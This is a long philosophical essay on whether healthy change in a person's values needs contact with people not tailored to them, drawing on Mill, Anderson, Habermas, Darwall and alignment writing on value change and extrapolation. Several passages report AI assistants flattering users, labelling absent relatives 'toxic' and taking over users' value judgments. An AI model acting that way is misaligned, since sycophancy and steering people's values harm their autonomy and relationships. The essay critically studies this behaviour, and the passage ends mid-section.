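# Does healthy value change require contact with agents not tailored to you?

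## What the question asks

People's values change over a lifetime, and much of that change comes from contact with other people. Parents, friends, colleagues and strangers have their own aims, which they don't usually change to suit whoever they are talking to. Developers build personalized AI assistants to adapt to each user, and many people now bring these assistants private questions they once brought to someone they knew. A proposal in AI research called value extrapolation goes further. It would work out what people would value after better information and reflection, and have an AI act on the result. Whether personalized assistants or value extrapolation could safely replace other people depends on what other people contribute. Healthy value change may require contact with agents who were not tailored to the person, or careful reflection or a well-designed artificial challenger may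 be enough.

Suppose Maya lent her brother a few thousand dollars two years ago to buy a van. He has repaid none of it, and at a family birthday he called it a gift. She is close to cutting him off for good, but first she has four conversations about it. One AI assistant agrees with her and helps her word the message. Another, instructed to challenge her, argues that she should keep talking to him. A friend who has known them both since school thinks she is right about the money, but mentions that her brother paid their mother's rent last winter. A stranger on a train, who grew up in a household where siblings didn't track what they owed each other, can't see what the loan has to do with whether they speak.

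Maya is invented, but assistants do get drawn into quarrels like hers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week of December 2025. In some of them, Claude called absent third parties "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about the relationship, without helping them work out what they themselves valued. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the riskiest, with about 8% carrying a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, or to take over the user's value judgments or value-laden actions. The team detected no conversation in which a user's value judgments had demonstrably become distorted, but a transcript would seldom show this, since people who come to regret a decision have little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

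### What would have to change in Maya

Value change means a lasting change in what a person cares about or judges right. Suppose Maya does stop speaking to her brother. That alone doesn't show that her values have changed. She may have learned that he gambled the loan away, which is a change of factual belief, or her anger may pass within days. But if she comes to think that relatives should settle debts exactly as strangers do, and two years later holds her cousins and herself to the same rule, her values have changed. Sharma and colleagues similarly define values as guiding principles that hold across situations, as opposed to preferences about a single situation.

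The AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, distinguishes three kinds of value change: replacement, development and refinement. In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one, as when Anna gives up meat because she has come to think that animals matter morally. In development, a value is added, as when Bob still prizes courage but comes to prize compassion as well. In refinement, an existing value becomes more precise, as when Clara, who used to think honesty meant not saying false things, comes to think it also rules out deceiving people by other means. Someone who obeys at gunpoint has changed only their behavior. Ammann adds that a real value change must have been able to go another way. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist or to believe that only a strong state keeps the peace. If only one of these had ever been possible, the child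 would merely be unfolding a value they already had.

A skeptic can answer that people's deepest values never change. Someone who likes chocolates and believes there are some in a yellow box will want the box and lose interest on finding it empty, but will like chocolates as much as before. Perhaps all apparent value change is like that, a new strategy for pursuing some fixed aim such as pleasure. Ammann replies that one can always invent a more abstract value to explain a change, but that doing so doesn't help predict what the person will come to care about. This doesn't prove that people have no fixed underlying values, but it does make the idea fairly useless for thinking about Maya, whose pursuit of "pleasure" is equally compatible with forgiving her brother and with never seeing him again.

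Value change is healthy when it happens through a sound process, meaning that the person can steer it, it responds to reasons, and the person still endorses it after learning how it came about. These conditions have a long history in the philosophy of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) surveys theories that base self-government on endorsing one's own desires, on the personal history behind those desires, or on a general capacity to respond to reasons. Endorsement is the most intuitive condition and has the best-known problem. Manipulation or oppression may taint a person's judgment as much as the desires she is judging, and asking whether she endorses her endorsement only raises the same problem again. Requiring that she know how the change came about reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, since a thoroughly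 indoctrinated person might learn the whole story and still endorse the change. Endorsement is therefore not enough to define healthy value change.

### The Value Change Problem

Ammann's series of posts, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, uses these distinctions to argue that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in keeping with human values, must ensure that the systems neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent the legitimate kind. Her workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, makes the same case and holds that both dangers are visible today. "Legitimate" is used here as in political philosophy, where it concerns how an institution acquired its power, not whether its decisions are good.

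Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the idea. Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects from his friend's enthusiasm that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and eventually loves it as she does. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls reasons like his "proleptic", meaning that they rest on a value the person can so far only partly grasp. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. She and Daniel end up with the same taste, so the taste itself cannot be what is wrong in her case. Ammann locates the difference in self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the process and remains able to slow it, stop it or turn it elsewhere. A recommendation algorithm shows Finley videos about jazz until, a few weeks later, Finley is obsessed. This case is harder to classify because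 nobody coerced Finley, but Finley also didn't begin with a sense of missing something, and the algorithm's owners were probably thinking about viewing time.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI can change people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that short conversations shifted people's moral ratings toward strictness or leniency for at least two weeks.

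Prevention is harder to observe because nothing happens. George, a hypothetical user, asks an assistant what hobby to take up. If the assistant optimizes for the values he already has, it will suggest things he is sure to like and leave out those he might have learned to love. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a related mechanism called value collapse. Once people express a value as a score, they attend to what the score captures and overlook the rest, including signs that the score has left something out. For example, students who watch their grade average may stop noticing whether they are curious.

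Maya's agreeable assistant could cause an unhealthy change by talking her from hurt into settled contempt for people who owe money. It could also prevent a healthy change, if she would otherwise have called the friend, heard about the rent, and come to care less about repayment. A record of the conversation would not show that this change had been prevented.

### Conversion, cults and binding oneself

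The self-determination criterion handles Daniel and Elsa well, but Ammann designed those examples to illustrate it. Religious conversion is a harder case. By the biblical account, Saul of Tarsus was traveling to Damascus to have Christians imprisoned when a light blinded him and the voice of the risen Christ asked why Saul was persecuting him. He became the missionary Paul. On a strict reading, the criterion makes this famous conversion illegitimate, because Saul had not sought the experience and could not have slowed it down.

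Most conversions are more gradual than Paul's. In *Religious conversion, transformative experience, and disagreement*, the philosopher Helen De Cruz draws on research showing that they usually build up from many small experiences and decisions, even among born-again Christians. People convert because their present outlook leaves some need unmet, because they grow fond of members of the new group, or because they hope that regular prayer will make them more disciplined. Few of these causes bear on whether the religion is true. De Cruz points out that the same goes for the beliefs people start with, which they mostly get from their parents. Brainwashing, she argues, does give a convert good reason to distrust the new belief. The gradual convert, who could have stopped attending at any time, passes Ammann's test fairly easily. Paul can pass too if steering applies to what he did after the vision,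 over years in which he could have gone home. That seems the right way to repair the test, but it makes the test more lenient than it first looked.

Elsa's cult is an easy case because its only purpose is to be sinister. The sociologist Eileen Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, followed more than a thousand people who agreed to attend residential workshops of the Unification Church, the new religion of Sun Myung Moon, in the London area in 1979. Of those who attended, 90% did not join, and most who joined left of their own accord within two years. The workshops were plainly not irresistible, although the popular explanation for the church's converts was brainwashing. Some of those who stayed may still not have chosen freely, because a technique's low success rate doesn't show how it affected each person.

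In *In God's Name*, Barker uses a definition of choice for individuals. To choose, a person reflects in the present, remembers the past, imagines possible futures, and lets previously formed values guide the decision. Barker sets this definition beside the story of a woman she calls Amy, who answered an advertisement for yoga classes. Amy liked the group's mixture of meditation and disaster relief, and told Barker that its ideology "fitted my way of thinking before joining". Up to this point, her case resembles that of Daniel and his concerts. Then the group detached her from her family and former friends, moved members who grew close to different parts of the world, and met her doubts by telling her not to intellectualize. Because everyone around her appeared to agree with the leadership, she found it increasingly hard to question what she heard or check it against anything. Amy went to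 prison for her part in an attempted hijacking. She met the definition of choice when she joined but gradually stopped meeting it, so anyone who applied it only at the time of joining would have missed the change.

Binding one's future self brings the two halves of self-determination into conflict. Maya knows that she always gives in by Christmas. She could ask her friend to block the brother's number and refuse to unblock it, whatever she says later. She would then have directed the process entirely, but she would have lost her means of correcting it. *Choosing for changing selves I*, a post on large life decisions, describes the underlying puzzle. Someone deciding whether to become a parent may expect a child to change what they value, and it is then unclear whether they should decide by their present values or by the ones they will have afterwards.

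One answer is to let the later self judge. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, write τ for the whole course of a person's dealings with an AI system and θ<sub>T</sub> for the person's preferences at the end of it. They admit a way of running the system only if

D(τ; θ<sub>T</sub>) ≤ ε

where D measures how strongly the person, looking back with preferences θ<sub>T</sub>, would rather things had gone differently, and ε is the regret one is prepared to tolerate. This is a sensible guard against assistants that please people now at their later expense. On its own it would wave Elsa's cult through, since θ<sub>T</sub> is precisely what the cult altered, and a perfect indoctrination brings D to zero. Kanwal and Tran accordingly treat it as one limit among several and want a bound on manipulation as well.

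No simple rule gets all these cases right. Banning people from binding themselves would rule out marriage vows, but allowing anything a person chose at the outset would excuse Amy's group. It probably matters how long the arrangement lasts, whether the person understood the terms, and whether someone outside it can still reopen it. Maya's blocked number mostly meets that last condition, provided her friend has good judgment.

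### Sound processes and good outcomes

Whether a process is healthy doesn't determine whether it ends well, so nothing so far settles whether Maya should speak to her brother. He may be a swindler, in which case the assistant that flattered her was right. Or the friend may use entirely fair means to persuade her to forgive a man who will do it again.

Ammann judges by process because a change of values also changes the standard for judging the result. Maya as she is now and Maya as she may become would judge the same outcome differently, and it is not obvious whose judgment should count. This approach rules out some changes that look very good, such as pressing a button that made everyone on earth peaceful overnight. Some philosophers think a purely procedural standard also permits too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they deny that a person who freely enters a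 life under someone else's command is autonomous, however well she reflected beforehand. Critics object that this reserves autonomy for people who live in approved ways. Maya's case could raise the same problem. If only reconciliation counted as healthy, the friend would win by definition, and a study that counted reconciliations would be measuring the researchers' opinion of families.

### What it is to be tailored

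A person or system is a tailored agent when its views, its manner or its presence in the conversation depends on how it fits one particular user. An agent can be tailored in one of these ways without the others, and we can tell which by asking what would change if the user, Maya, were different.

Suppose Maya had arrived wanting to make peace with her brother. The agreeable assistant would have backed that too, so its opinion is tailored to her. Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI system affirms people in this way whether or not they merit it. The challenging assistant's opinion depends just as much on Maya's, because it takes the opposite view. If she had wanted peace, it would have argued for cutting him off.

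An agent can tailor how it presents a view without tailoring the view itself. The friend's view of the loan is her own, but she waits for a good moment and words it so that Maya can bear to hear it. Most people would call that tact. Closer tailoring can go beyond tact. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) warns that framing an argument around a person's own values may lower resistance to it and may also bypass critical reflection. An assistant that has learned how much Maya values fairness could present any conclusion to her in terms of fairness. Kanwal and Tran's model uses one variable for what a system does and another for how it frames options and presents information.

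Selection is the easiest kind of tailoring to miss, because the speaker may be wholly sincere. Suppose an app had seated the stranger next to Maya because people with her profile tend to soften after talking to people with his. He would still be giving his own views, but someone would have fitted the encounter to her. Much of this selection happens without an app. Maya and her friend chose each other, and De Cruz notes that people also give friends' testimony more weight than a stranger's, partly because they expect goodwill from friends. So the friend's opinion of the loan is independent, though she is partly tailored to Maya by long mutual selection. The stranger on the train, if chance put him there, is about as independent as a conversation partner can be.

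An independent agent, then, is someone who formed their views and aims without regard to fitting you. They need not disagree with you. The stranger might have sided with Maya, and she would have learned more from his agreement than from the assistant's. If the friend agrees with Maya 80% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong, then starting from even odds, the friend's agreement raises the chance that she is right to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. An assistant that always agrees leaves that chance at 50%, and so does one that always objects, though its arguments may still be useful to her.

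An independent agent does not have to be an adversary, either. During her research, Barker lived in Unification Church centers for days or weeks at a time without joining. Members could discuss things with her that they could hardly raise with other outsiders, whom they thought satanic, or with fellow members, who might report them. Parents who could no longer talk to their converted children also asked for her help. She found that an emotionally uninvolved person who understood something of both sides could often get parents and children talking again.

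### Three claims of different strength

"Healthy value change requires independent others" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may leave the others untouched.

The strongest version of the claim is that every healthy change in a person's values involves dealing with an independent agent during that change. One clear counterexample would refute it. Clara, alone on a walk, might realize that she has been misleading people without ever lying to them, and resolve to stop. Or Maya might talk only to an assistant fitted to her in every respect and come away with a view that she steered toward, has reasons for, and still holds after reading the assistant's instructions. Clara did get her idea of honesty from other people, through books and a shared language, but a defender who relies on this has replaced the claim about single changes with one about whole lives.

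On the whole-life version, a person needs independent others at some stage, or regularly, to become and remain someone whose values develop well. Clara's walk doesn't contradict this, because she grew up among people who were not tailored to her. A counterexample would be someone whose company was tailored from early childhood and who still became a sound judge of reasons. No such person exists yet, so the evidence has to come from less extreme comparisons. Philosophers already accept part of the claim. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, mentions the idea of social "scaffolding" that people need to develop and keep autonomy. But this scaffolding includes technology and the built environment as well as personal relations, so the need for it is not yet a reason to think that support must come from somebody independent.

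The version about societies holds that a population's values will not improve unless its members keep meeting others who are not tailored to them. This could be true even if the whole-life version were false, because every citizen might develop soundly with a good personal assistant while objections that only a few people are placed to raise never reached anyone else. It could also be false while the whole-life version was true, if a few people who mix widely were enough to improve the whole population's values. A counterexample would be a society that kept correcting its moral mistakes even though most of its members heard mainly from tailored agents, perhaps because those agents faithfully passed on what other people thought. Unlike the other two versions, this one makes a claim about outcomes, so its defenders must either say what better values are or claim only that the society changed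 its values by a process its members could steer.

All three are claims of necessity, and contact with independent agents may be necessary and still go terribly wrong. Elsa's cult was independent to the extent that its doctrine took shape without any thought of her, but it doesn't count against any of the three claims. Averages are also limited evidence here. If people who meet strangers change for the better more often than people who don't, then strangers are useful, but one person who changed for the better without meeting any would still refute the strongest version.

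## The case that independent people are needed

The best arguments for needing independent people come mostly from philosophers who were not thinking about AI. John Stuart Mill worried about conformity in Victorian England. Elizabeth Anderson studies how societies came to reject slavery, and Jürgen Habermas and Stephen Darwall wrote about what makes a moral demand binding. Their arguments are compatible, but they differ on who is needed. Mill would want Maya to hear from somebody who sincerely thinks she is wrong about the loan, whereas on Darwall's account the person who matters most is her brother.

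### Hearing objections from people who believe them

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that people who know only their own side of a disputed question don't properly understand even that side. Geometry is an exception because all the argument is on one side, so a student can learn the proofs without meeting someone who denies them. In morals, religion and politics there are reasons on both sides, and by Mill's estimate three-quarters of the case for any view consists in explaining away whatever seems to favor its rivals. Someone who has never felt drawn to the rival view can't tell whether the explanation works.

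Mill then argues that students must hear objections "from persons who actually believe them" and who do their utmost to defend them, because a teacher who rejects a view tends to present it in an easily refuted form, alongside the refutation. The stranger on the train has lived by the idea that siblings don't keep accounts. He can tell Maya how his family coped when one of them took advantage, and he can answer her when she says that her brother is taking advantage of her. An assistant summarizing his position might well give her a tidier, weaker version.

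Mill thought that people who never face opposition also lose their sense of what their own values mean. The Christians he knew believed that the poor are blessed, but looked to their neighbors to see how far to act on it. So a value can stop guiding someone's conduct even if they never reject it. Mill thought the early Christians had felt what the words meant because they had to defend their faith against a hostile world. But a persecuted sect also attracts unusually committed people, and their commitment may explain the difference better than the opposition does.

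The main objection comes from Mill himself. Where an important truth has no opponents, he says, we must imagine them and give them the best arguments a skillful devil's advocate could invent. He wants teachers to find "some contrivance" that makes the difficulties as vivid as an eager opponent would, and he cites Socrates' questioning and the disputations of medieval universities as older examples. He even allows that a person can do all this alone, though with much more labor. If a contrivance is enough, a sincere opponent is not strictly necessary, and a language model trained on the writings of many sincere believers looks like a better contrivance than a medieval disputation.

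Mill's defenders can reply that he offers the devil's advocate only as a second best, since he calls it worse than absurd to turn away real opponents when they present themselves. They can add that someone has to check the imitation. The only way to know that a devil's advocate has found the strongest case is to compare it with what believers say, and believers keep thinking of new arguments. This reply is sound, but it only shows that sincere opponents must exist somewhere, not that Maya has to talk to one. Psychologists have run experiments on how much a listener loses when the opponent is playing a part.

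Mill also weakens the case for personal contact when he admits that free discussion often hardens the people who are arguing and mostly benefits the calmer bystander. Maya is a party to her quarrel, so she might learn more from overhearing two other families argue about a loan than from arguing with the stranger herself. Mill gives her good reason to listen to independent people, but that is a much weaker requirement than having to deal with them.

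### Blind spots and the abolition of slavery

A devil's advocate can raise only the objections that somebody thinks of, and people with a blind spot are badly placed to think of the ones they most need. Selecting challenges also requires judging which ones are serious. People who select their own make that judgment from within the outlook that needs correcting, and a system that models them from what they have said and chosen will tend to reproduce it. Correction therefore has to start with someone who doesn't share the outlook, and the people whom the outlook harms are the most likely to see what is wrong with it.

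John Newton, the Anglican priest who wrote "Amazing Grace", had earlier captained a slave ship. According to the Open University's *Wilberforce and slavery*, he had found the trade disagreeable but had no moral scruples about it at the time. A lecture in Gresham College's *Slavery* quotes a journal entry he wrote off the coast of West Africa, thanking divine providence for letting him discover the captives' plan to revolt. He had put boys in irons and thumbscrews to make them confess. Newton was devout, and he saw nothing in this to repent. An adviser that knew him only through his journals might have questioned him closely about prayer or pride, because he already regarded those as matters of sin.

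The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts how Anderson opens a lecture on moral progress with Newton's life. Newton came to look back on the slave trade with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it seriously. Anderson attributes this to powerful people's tendency to mistake their own interests for moral right until somebody contests them. In Britain, local antislavery groups did so by flooding Parliament with petitions, and citizens across social and religious divides boycotted sugar grown by slaves. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) credits these activists and the resistance of enslaved people in the colonies with ending the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833.

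Anderson calls this kind of action "contention". People refuse the rules they live under, say why, and disrupt ordinary life enough that others can't ignore them. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she uses the French philosopher Condorcet to explain why she thinks argument alone falls short. Condorcet condemned slavery and wanted women to have equal rights immediately. But because he feared for the economy and the slaveholders' fortunes, he proposed freeing slaves so gradually that most of those born into slavery in his day would have waited decades. He was intelligent and well-meaning and had reached the right conclusion about slavery, but he was still far too willing to let other people wait.

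Enslaved people also supplied evidence that nobody could have obtained by imagining their lives. American slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson answers that slaves steadily escaped north, while free workers did not steadily go south and ask to be enslaved. Each escape also showed that someone did not accept being enslaved.

In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Anderson (2013) asks how we can know that abolition was moral learning without assuming that our current beliefs are right. She proposes judging the method by which people changed their views. In the Prindle interview, she compares techniques for correcting bias to double-blind drug trials, which make a result more trustworthy but don't guarantee that it is true. Ammann similarly judges value change by its process.

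Anderson's history is harder to defend. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says that slaves periodically attacked slavery in many civilizations, but that no lasting and successful moral campaign against it arose until the British one. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces that campaign's timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath. Meanwhile, industrial growth was giving influence to people who had little stake in slavery. Newton's life also poses a problem for Anderson. For years he was within a few yards of captives who clearly objected to the slave trade, but he learned only to watch them more carefully.

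Anderson can answer that resistance was necessary but not enough, since it changed British opinion only once it had allies and a Parliament open to pressure. Newton could suppress the objection with irons, and she says that people who can act with impunity insulate themselves from criticism. This applies more mildly to Maya, who can close an annoying app more easily than she can avoid her brother at Christmas.

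The harmed party doesn't always have to speak for itself. Some laws protect animals, small children and future generations, who can't campaign on their own behalf. Advocates spoke for them, and those advocates were independent of the people they addressed. The claim therefore has to be narrowed to say that somebody outside the outlook must raise the objection. An AI system could draw on everything anyone has written about family debts to do this, but it would still have to choose which of those writings to show Maya. If it chose by what she would find reasonable, its selection would have the same blind spot she does.

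### What other people can actually accept

Anderson thinks of moral principles as rules that people could will together, and she doubts that philosophers, a small and unrepresentative group, can work out alone what everyone else could accept. Habermas makes a stricter version of this claim in *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983). He holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept the foreseeable effects on each person's interests if everyone followed it, and that finding this out takes a real discussion. Nobody else can finally settle what your interests are, but you can misdescribe them, and you often discover this when someone questions your description. A thinker who imagines other people's answers will base them on a private picture of what those people want.

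The political philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it. The thought experiment is meant to make people impartial, but Habermas objects that one person can carry it out alone.

Suppose Maya does come to treat family debts like any others. She imagines a cousin complaining that he can't afford this, finds a fair answer, and is satisfied. If she asked her actual cousin, he might tell her that he gave her parents money when she was small and never mentioned it again because he thought of it as a gift. She would then have to decide whether her family should repay him. Her imagined cousin could not have brought this up, because she didn't know about it.

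Habermas's own wording creates the difficulty, because his principle is about what people could accept. No real discussion has ever included everyone a moral norm affects, let alone without pressure or a deadline. Some people are always absent, so someone has to imagine what they would say. If we may imagine the absent, it is not obvious why we may not imagine everyone, provided we do it accurately. For example, a simulation with enough information about the cousin would mention the money.

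A defender of Habermas can make the practical reply that nobody could tell whether the simulation was accurate without asking the cousin. Anderson makes the related point in the Prindle interview that people deliberate carefully about major decisions in their own lives and still regret them, and she expects them to do worse when the deliberation is only simulated. A more philosophical reply is that agreement is something people do. A perfect opinion poll could predict the winner of an election, but it wouldn't put anyone in office. However, if a norm can be right whether or not anyone agrees to it, then agreement is only evidence that the norm is right, and a good enough forecast would be evidence too. The practical reply is better because it holds whether or not a norm's rightness depends on agreement, and it applies to every simulation that anyone can currently build.

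Habermas's requirement also doesn't cover all value change. He separates norms, which bind everyone, from questions about what kind of life is good for a particular person. Daniel didn't need anyone's consent to come to love jazz. Where the requirement does apply, the people who must take part are those the norm affects. Most of them, like Maya's cousins, will be independent of her anyway. But the norm doesn't affect the stranger on the train, who therefore has no claim to take part despite being the most independent person she talks to.

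### Standing to make a demand

Darwall begins *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) with the example of someone standing on your foot. You could point out that this hurts and that pain is bad, which gives anyone who can relieve the pain a reason to do so. A passerby could state that reason as well as you could. You could also demand that he move because it is your foot. You would then be assuming that you have the authority to demand this and that he must answer to you if he refuses. Darwall calls this kind of reason "second-personal" because it depends on one person's authority to address a claim to another. He argues that being morally obligated to do something always means being answerable to someone with the standing to demand it of you.

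The challenging assistant can tell Maya that her brother deserves a hearing, but only he can demand it as something she owes him, or forgive her for refusing. Anderson (2015) treats contention similarly, arguing that when oppressed people press their claims, the powerful can no longer merely speculate about them and have to answer to them. If healthy value change includes learning to respect such claims, people plausibly need practice with others who can make them.

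But Darwall's own theory leaves a way around this. He holds that any member of the moral community can make moral demands on its behalf, and that people can make these demands of themselves, for example by feeling guilty. Clara held herself to account on her walk with nobody else present. The natural reply is that people learn to do this because others have first held them to account, and that they grow lenient with themselves without reminders. That may well be true, but it is a psychological claim that an analysis of obligation can't establish.

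In her 2026 *Science* commentary *In defense of social friction*, Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defends social friction, the disagreement and discomfort that come with asking real people for advice. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. She thinks people who get distorted feedback become worse at navigating the real social world. Neuroscience News describes the worry as one about accountability, because friction makes people consider another perspective and moral growth depends on that.

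Friction with other people gives feedback that depends on what a person does and how it affects others. If Maya accuses her brother unfairly, he may shout or go quiet, their mother will hear about it, and Maya will have to live with the result. None of this happens if she makes the accusation to a chatbot. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest that talking to chatbots could affect how people treat each other, because human manners developed among people who could return a favor or bear a grudge, whereas a chatbot complies instantly and what the user says to it has almost no consequences. They call the possible carryover of habits from talking to machines into talking to people "norm leakage". So far this is mainly a hypothesis, with some early experimental evidence of short-term effects on social judgment.

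Perry's evidence supports a weaker claim than the one she makes. Her commentary accompanied experiments in which agreeable chatbots made people less willing to apologize, but the comparison groups also got their advice from chatbots, only less agreeable ones. The experiments are good evidence against flattery, but they don't show that a person does better than a chatbot that is willing to disagree. According to Neuroscience News, Perry also grants that developers could in principle optimize AI for users' long-term development, though she thinks market incentives discourage this. Her case against relying on assistants therefore depends partly on a prediction about what companies will choose to sell.

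This part of Darwall's argument holds however good the technology becomes, because no design could give an assistant the brother's standing. It explains why Maya owes her brother an answer and why she can't meet that obligation by talking to something else. She might still learn of the obligation from a source other than her brother, perhaps the assistant or a novel.

### People who changed alone or with a book

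William Henry Brisbane was born in 1806 into a slaveholding family in South Carolina, and as editor of a Baptist newspaper he attacked religious opponents of slavery. Furman University's *Furman's Legacy of Slavery* recounts that he turned against slavery after he tried and failed to refute an antislavery text by Francis Wayland, a prominent Baptist educator. He freed his slaves, moved north and explained the change in a speech in Cincinnati, available in the Wisconsin Historical Society's *A former slaveholder explains how he became an abolitionist, 1840*. This looks like healthy value change, because Brisbane chose to take on the argument, could have stopped at any point, was persuaded by reasons and defended the result in public.

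Mill is another example. In his *Autobiography* (1873) he describes asking himself, at twenty, whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about. He realized he would not, and fell into a depression he felt he could discuss with nobody, least of all his father, who had planned his entire education. He began to recover while reading the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel. Two years later he read Wordsworth, and came to value the cultivation of feeling, which his upbringing had neglected. Mill wanted people to hear opposing views from living people who believed them, but he owed one of his own most important values to a book of poetry.

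These cases refute the claim that every healthy change needs an independent agent only if a book doesn't count as one. A book has no aims and so isn't an agent, but its author is. Wayland did not form his views to suit Brisbane, and his printed arguments stayed the same when Brisbane objected. A book can therefore meet most of Mill's requirement, since it gives the reader a sincere believer's best arguments, and it can supply an objection the reader would never have thought of. But it can't provide contingent feedback. Wayland couldn't notice if Brisbane dodged a point, and Brisbane could have shut the book and gone on as before. The lack of feedback may sometimes help, because a proud newspaper editor probably finds it easier to lose an argument when his opponent isn't in the room.

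Reading can still be tailored to the reader. Brisbane came across Wayland's argument because he was looking for someone to argue with, but a recommendation system could choose all of a person's books to suit them without changing a word of the text. If an AI system wrote a novel for a single reader, all of it would be tailored to that reader, even if the characters seemed strange.

Fiction raises a further problem, because the people readers come to care about don't exist. Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) turned many northern readers against slavery through enslaved characters that Stowe, a white northerner, had invented. Stowe was independent of her readers, so they did get a view from outside. But a century later the novelist James Baldwin attacked the book for sentimentality and for denying its hero his full humanity. Stowe's readers had learned to care about enslaved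 people partly by caring about her idea of them. Habermas expects this distortion when one person imagines everybody else's part, and readers can't detect it from the novel alone.

Solitary reflection is a harder case for the claim than reading. According to the Open University, moral philosophers mostly took slavery for granted, and Britain had no organized, principled critique of it until John Woolman and his fellow Quakers wrote against it. Woolman recalls in his *Journal* that, as a young shop assistant in New Jersey, he had to write a bill of sale for a Black woman his employer had sold. He wrote it, but was so troubled that he told his employer and the buyer he thought slaveholding inconsistent with Christianity. Nobody had argued him into this view, and the woman says nothing in his account. He seems to have drawn the objection from the religion he shared with the two men. An outlook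 can evidently contain what is needed to correct it, but such correction is unreliable, since Newton had much the same scriptures and thanked God for uncovering the revolt.

We should therefore reject the claim that every healthy change involves dealing with an independent agent. If dealing with someone requires an exchange, Brisbane and Mill are counterexamples. If reading someone's work is enough, they aren't, but Woolman and Clara still are. On that reading, the claim also loses most of its relevance to AI, because a tailored assistant could show its user Wayland's text as easily as a library could.

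These cases don't refute the whole-life version, because none of these men grew up among people tailored to him. Brisbane attacked abolitionists in print before he changed his mind. Woolman was raised among Quakers, and Mill belonged to a debating society where members defended views he rejected. The best reason to believe the whole-life version is the idea that people learn to hold themselves to account after others have held them to account. Supporting that idea requires evidence about how children and adults develop.

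The claim is strongest when it is about whole societies. Brisbane could change his mind alone with a book only because Wayland had published something that slaveholders had not asked for and did not want to hear. A few solitary readers can rely on other people's dissent in this way, but a whole population can't, because someone has to dissent. This doesn't mean that every citizen must meet the dissenters, since a faithful assistant might pass on their arguments, as a library does. But Wayland was a well-known educator with a publisher, while most enslaved people had no means of publishing anything, and much of what they had to say reached Britain as news of a revolt.

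## Extrapolated values and the case that reflection is enough

Brisbane turned against slavery while trying to refute a book, and Woolman seems to have needed only his own conscience. Some philosophers would find neither case surprising, because they think a change of values is sound if the person had good information, enough time and careful reasoning, no matter who supplied them. On this view, other people are useful because they know things and notice mistakes. If Maya needed to hear about the rent, her mother's bank statement would have worked as well as the friend did.

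That would make independent people replaceable in principle. Ideal reflection might even work better than talking to other people, because it would take in every relevant fact, while Maya can only talk to a few people and most of them know little about the loan. Nobody can reflect that well, so defenders of the view ask what a person would value if they could. Under value extrapolation, a machine would work out the answer.

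### An adviser who knows everything

People often want things that are bad for them because they have the facts wrong. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, the AI researcher Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author give the example of someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. To work out what is good for you, we have to ask what a fully informed version of you would want you to want, not just what she would want for herself. She wouldn't want to look up when tonight's film starts, because she would already know, but looking it up may be what you should do.

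Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) builds an account of a person's good on this idea. Your good is what you would want yourself to want if you had full and vivid knowledge of yourself and your circumstances and made no mistakes in reasoning. In one of Railton's examples, a homesick traveler named Lonnie craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead. Philosophers call this an ideal-adviser theory, and versions of it go back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874.

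Maya's ideal adviser would know about the rent, whether the brother ever meant to repay the money, and what the next twenty years would be like for Maya with and without him. But the adviser would advise Maya on what is good for Maya, which may differ from what Maya owes her brother. This kind of adviser therefore covers only some of the values that might change.

The philosopher David Enoch has asked why anyone who thinks that value comes from our desires should want to improve those desires first. We change the battery in a watch because the watch can be wrong about the time. If the watch's reading determined the time, it could never be wrong, and we would have no reason to change the battery. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), David Sobel replies that better information shows people what their options are really like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might have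 them rinse their mouth between flavors, make sure they are equally hungry for each one, and vary the order. We can do this without first deciding which flavor ought to win.

If Sobel is right, the information needs to be accurate, but a friend, a stranger or a computer could supply it equally well. An adviser tailored to Maya would do her no harm as long as it told her everything. But the comparison with ice cream assumes that tasting doesn't change the taster. That is true of trying pistachio, but living through five years of estrangement may change what a person cares about.

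### How coherent extrapolated volition works

An ideal adviser is imaginary, so an AI system that acted on its advice would need actual instructions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed one way to write them. He asked what the builders of a superintelligent system powerful enough to shape humanity's future should tell it to do, if they were sure it would comply.

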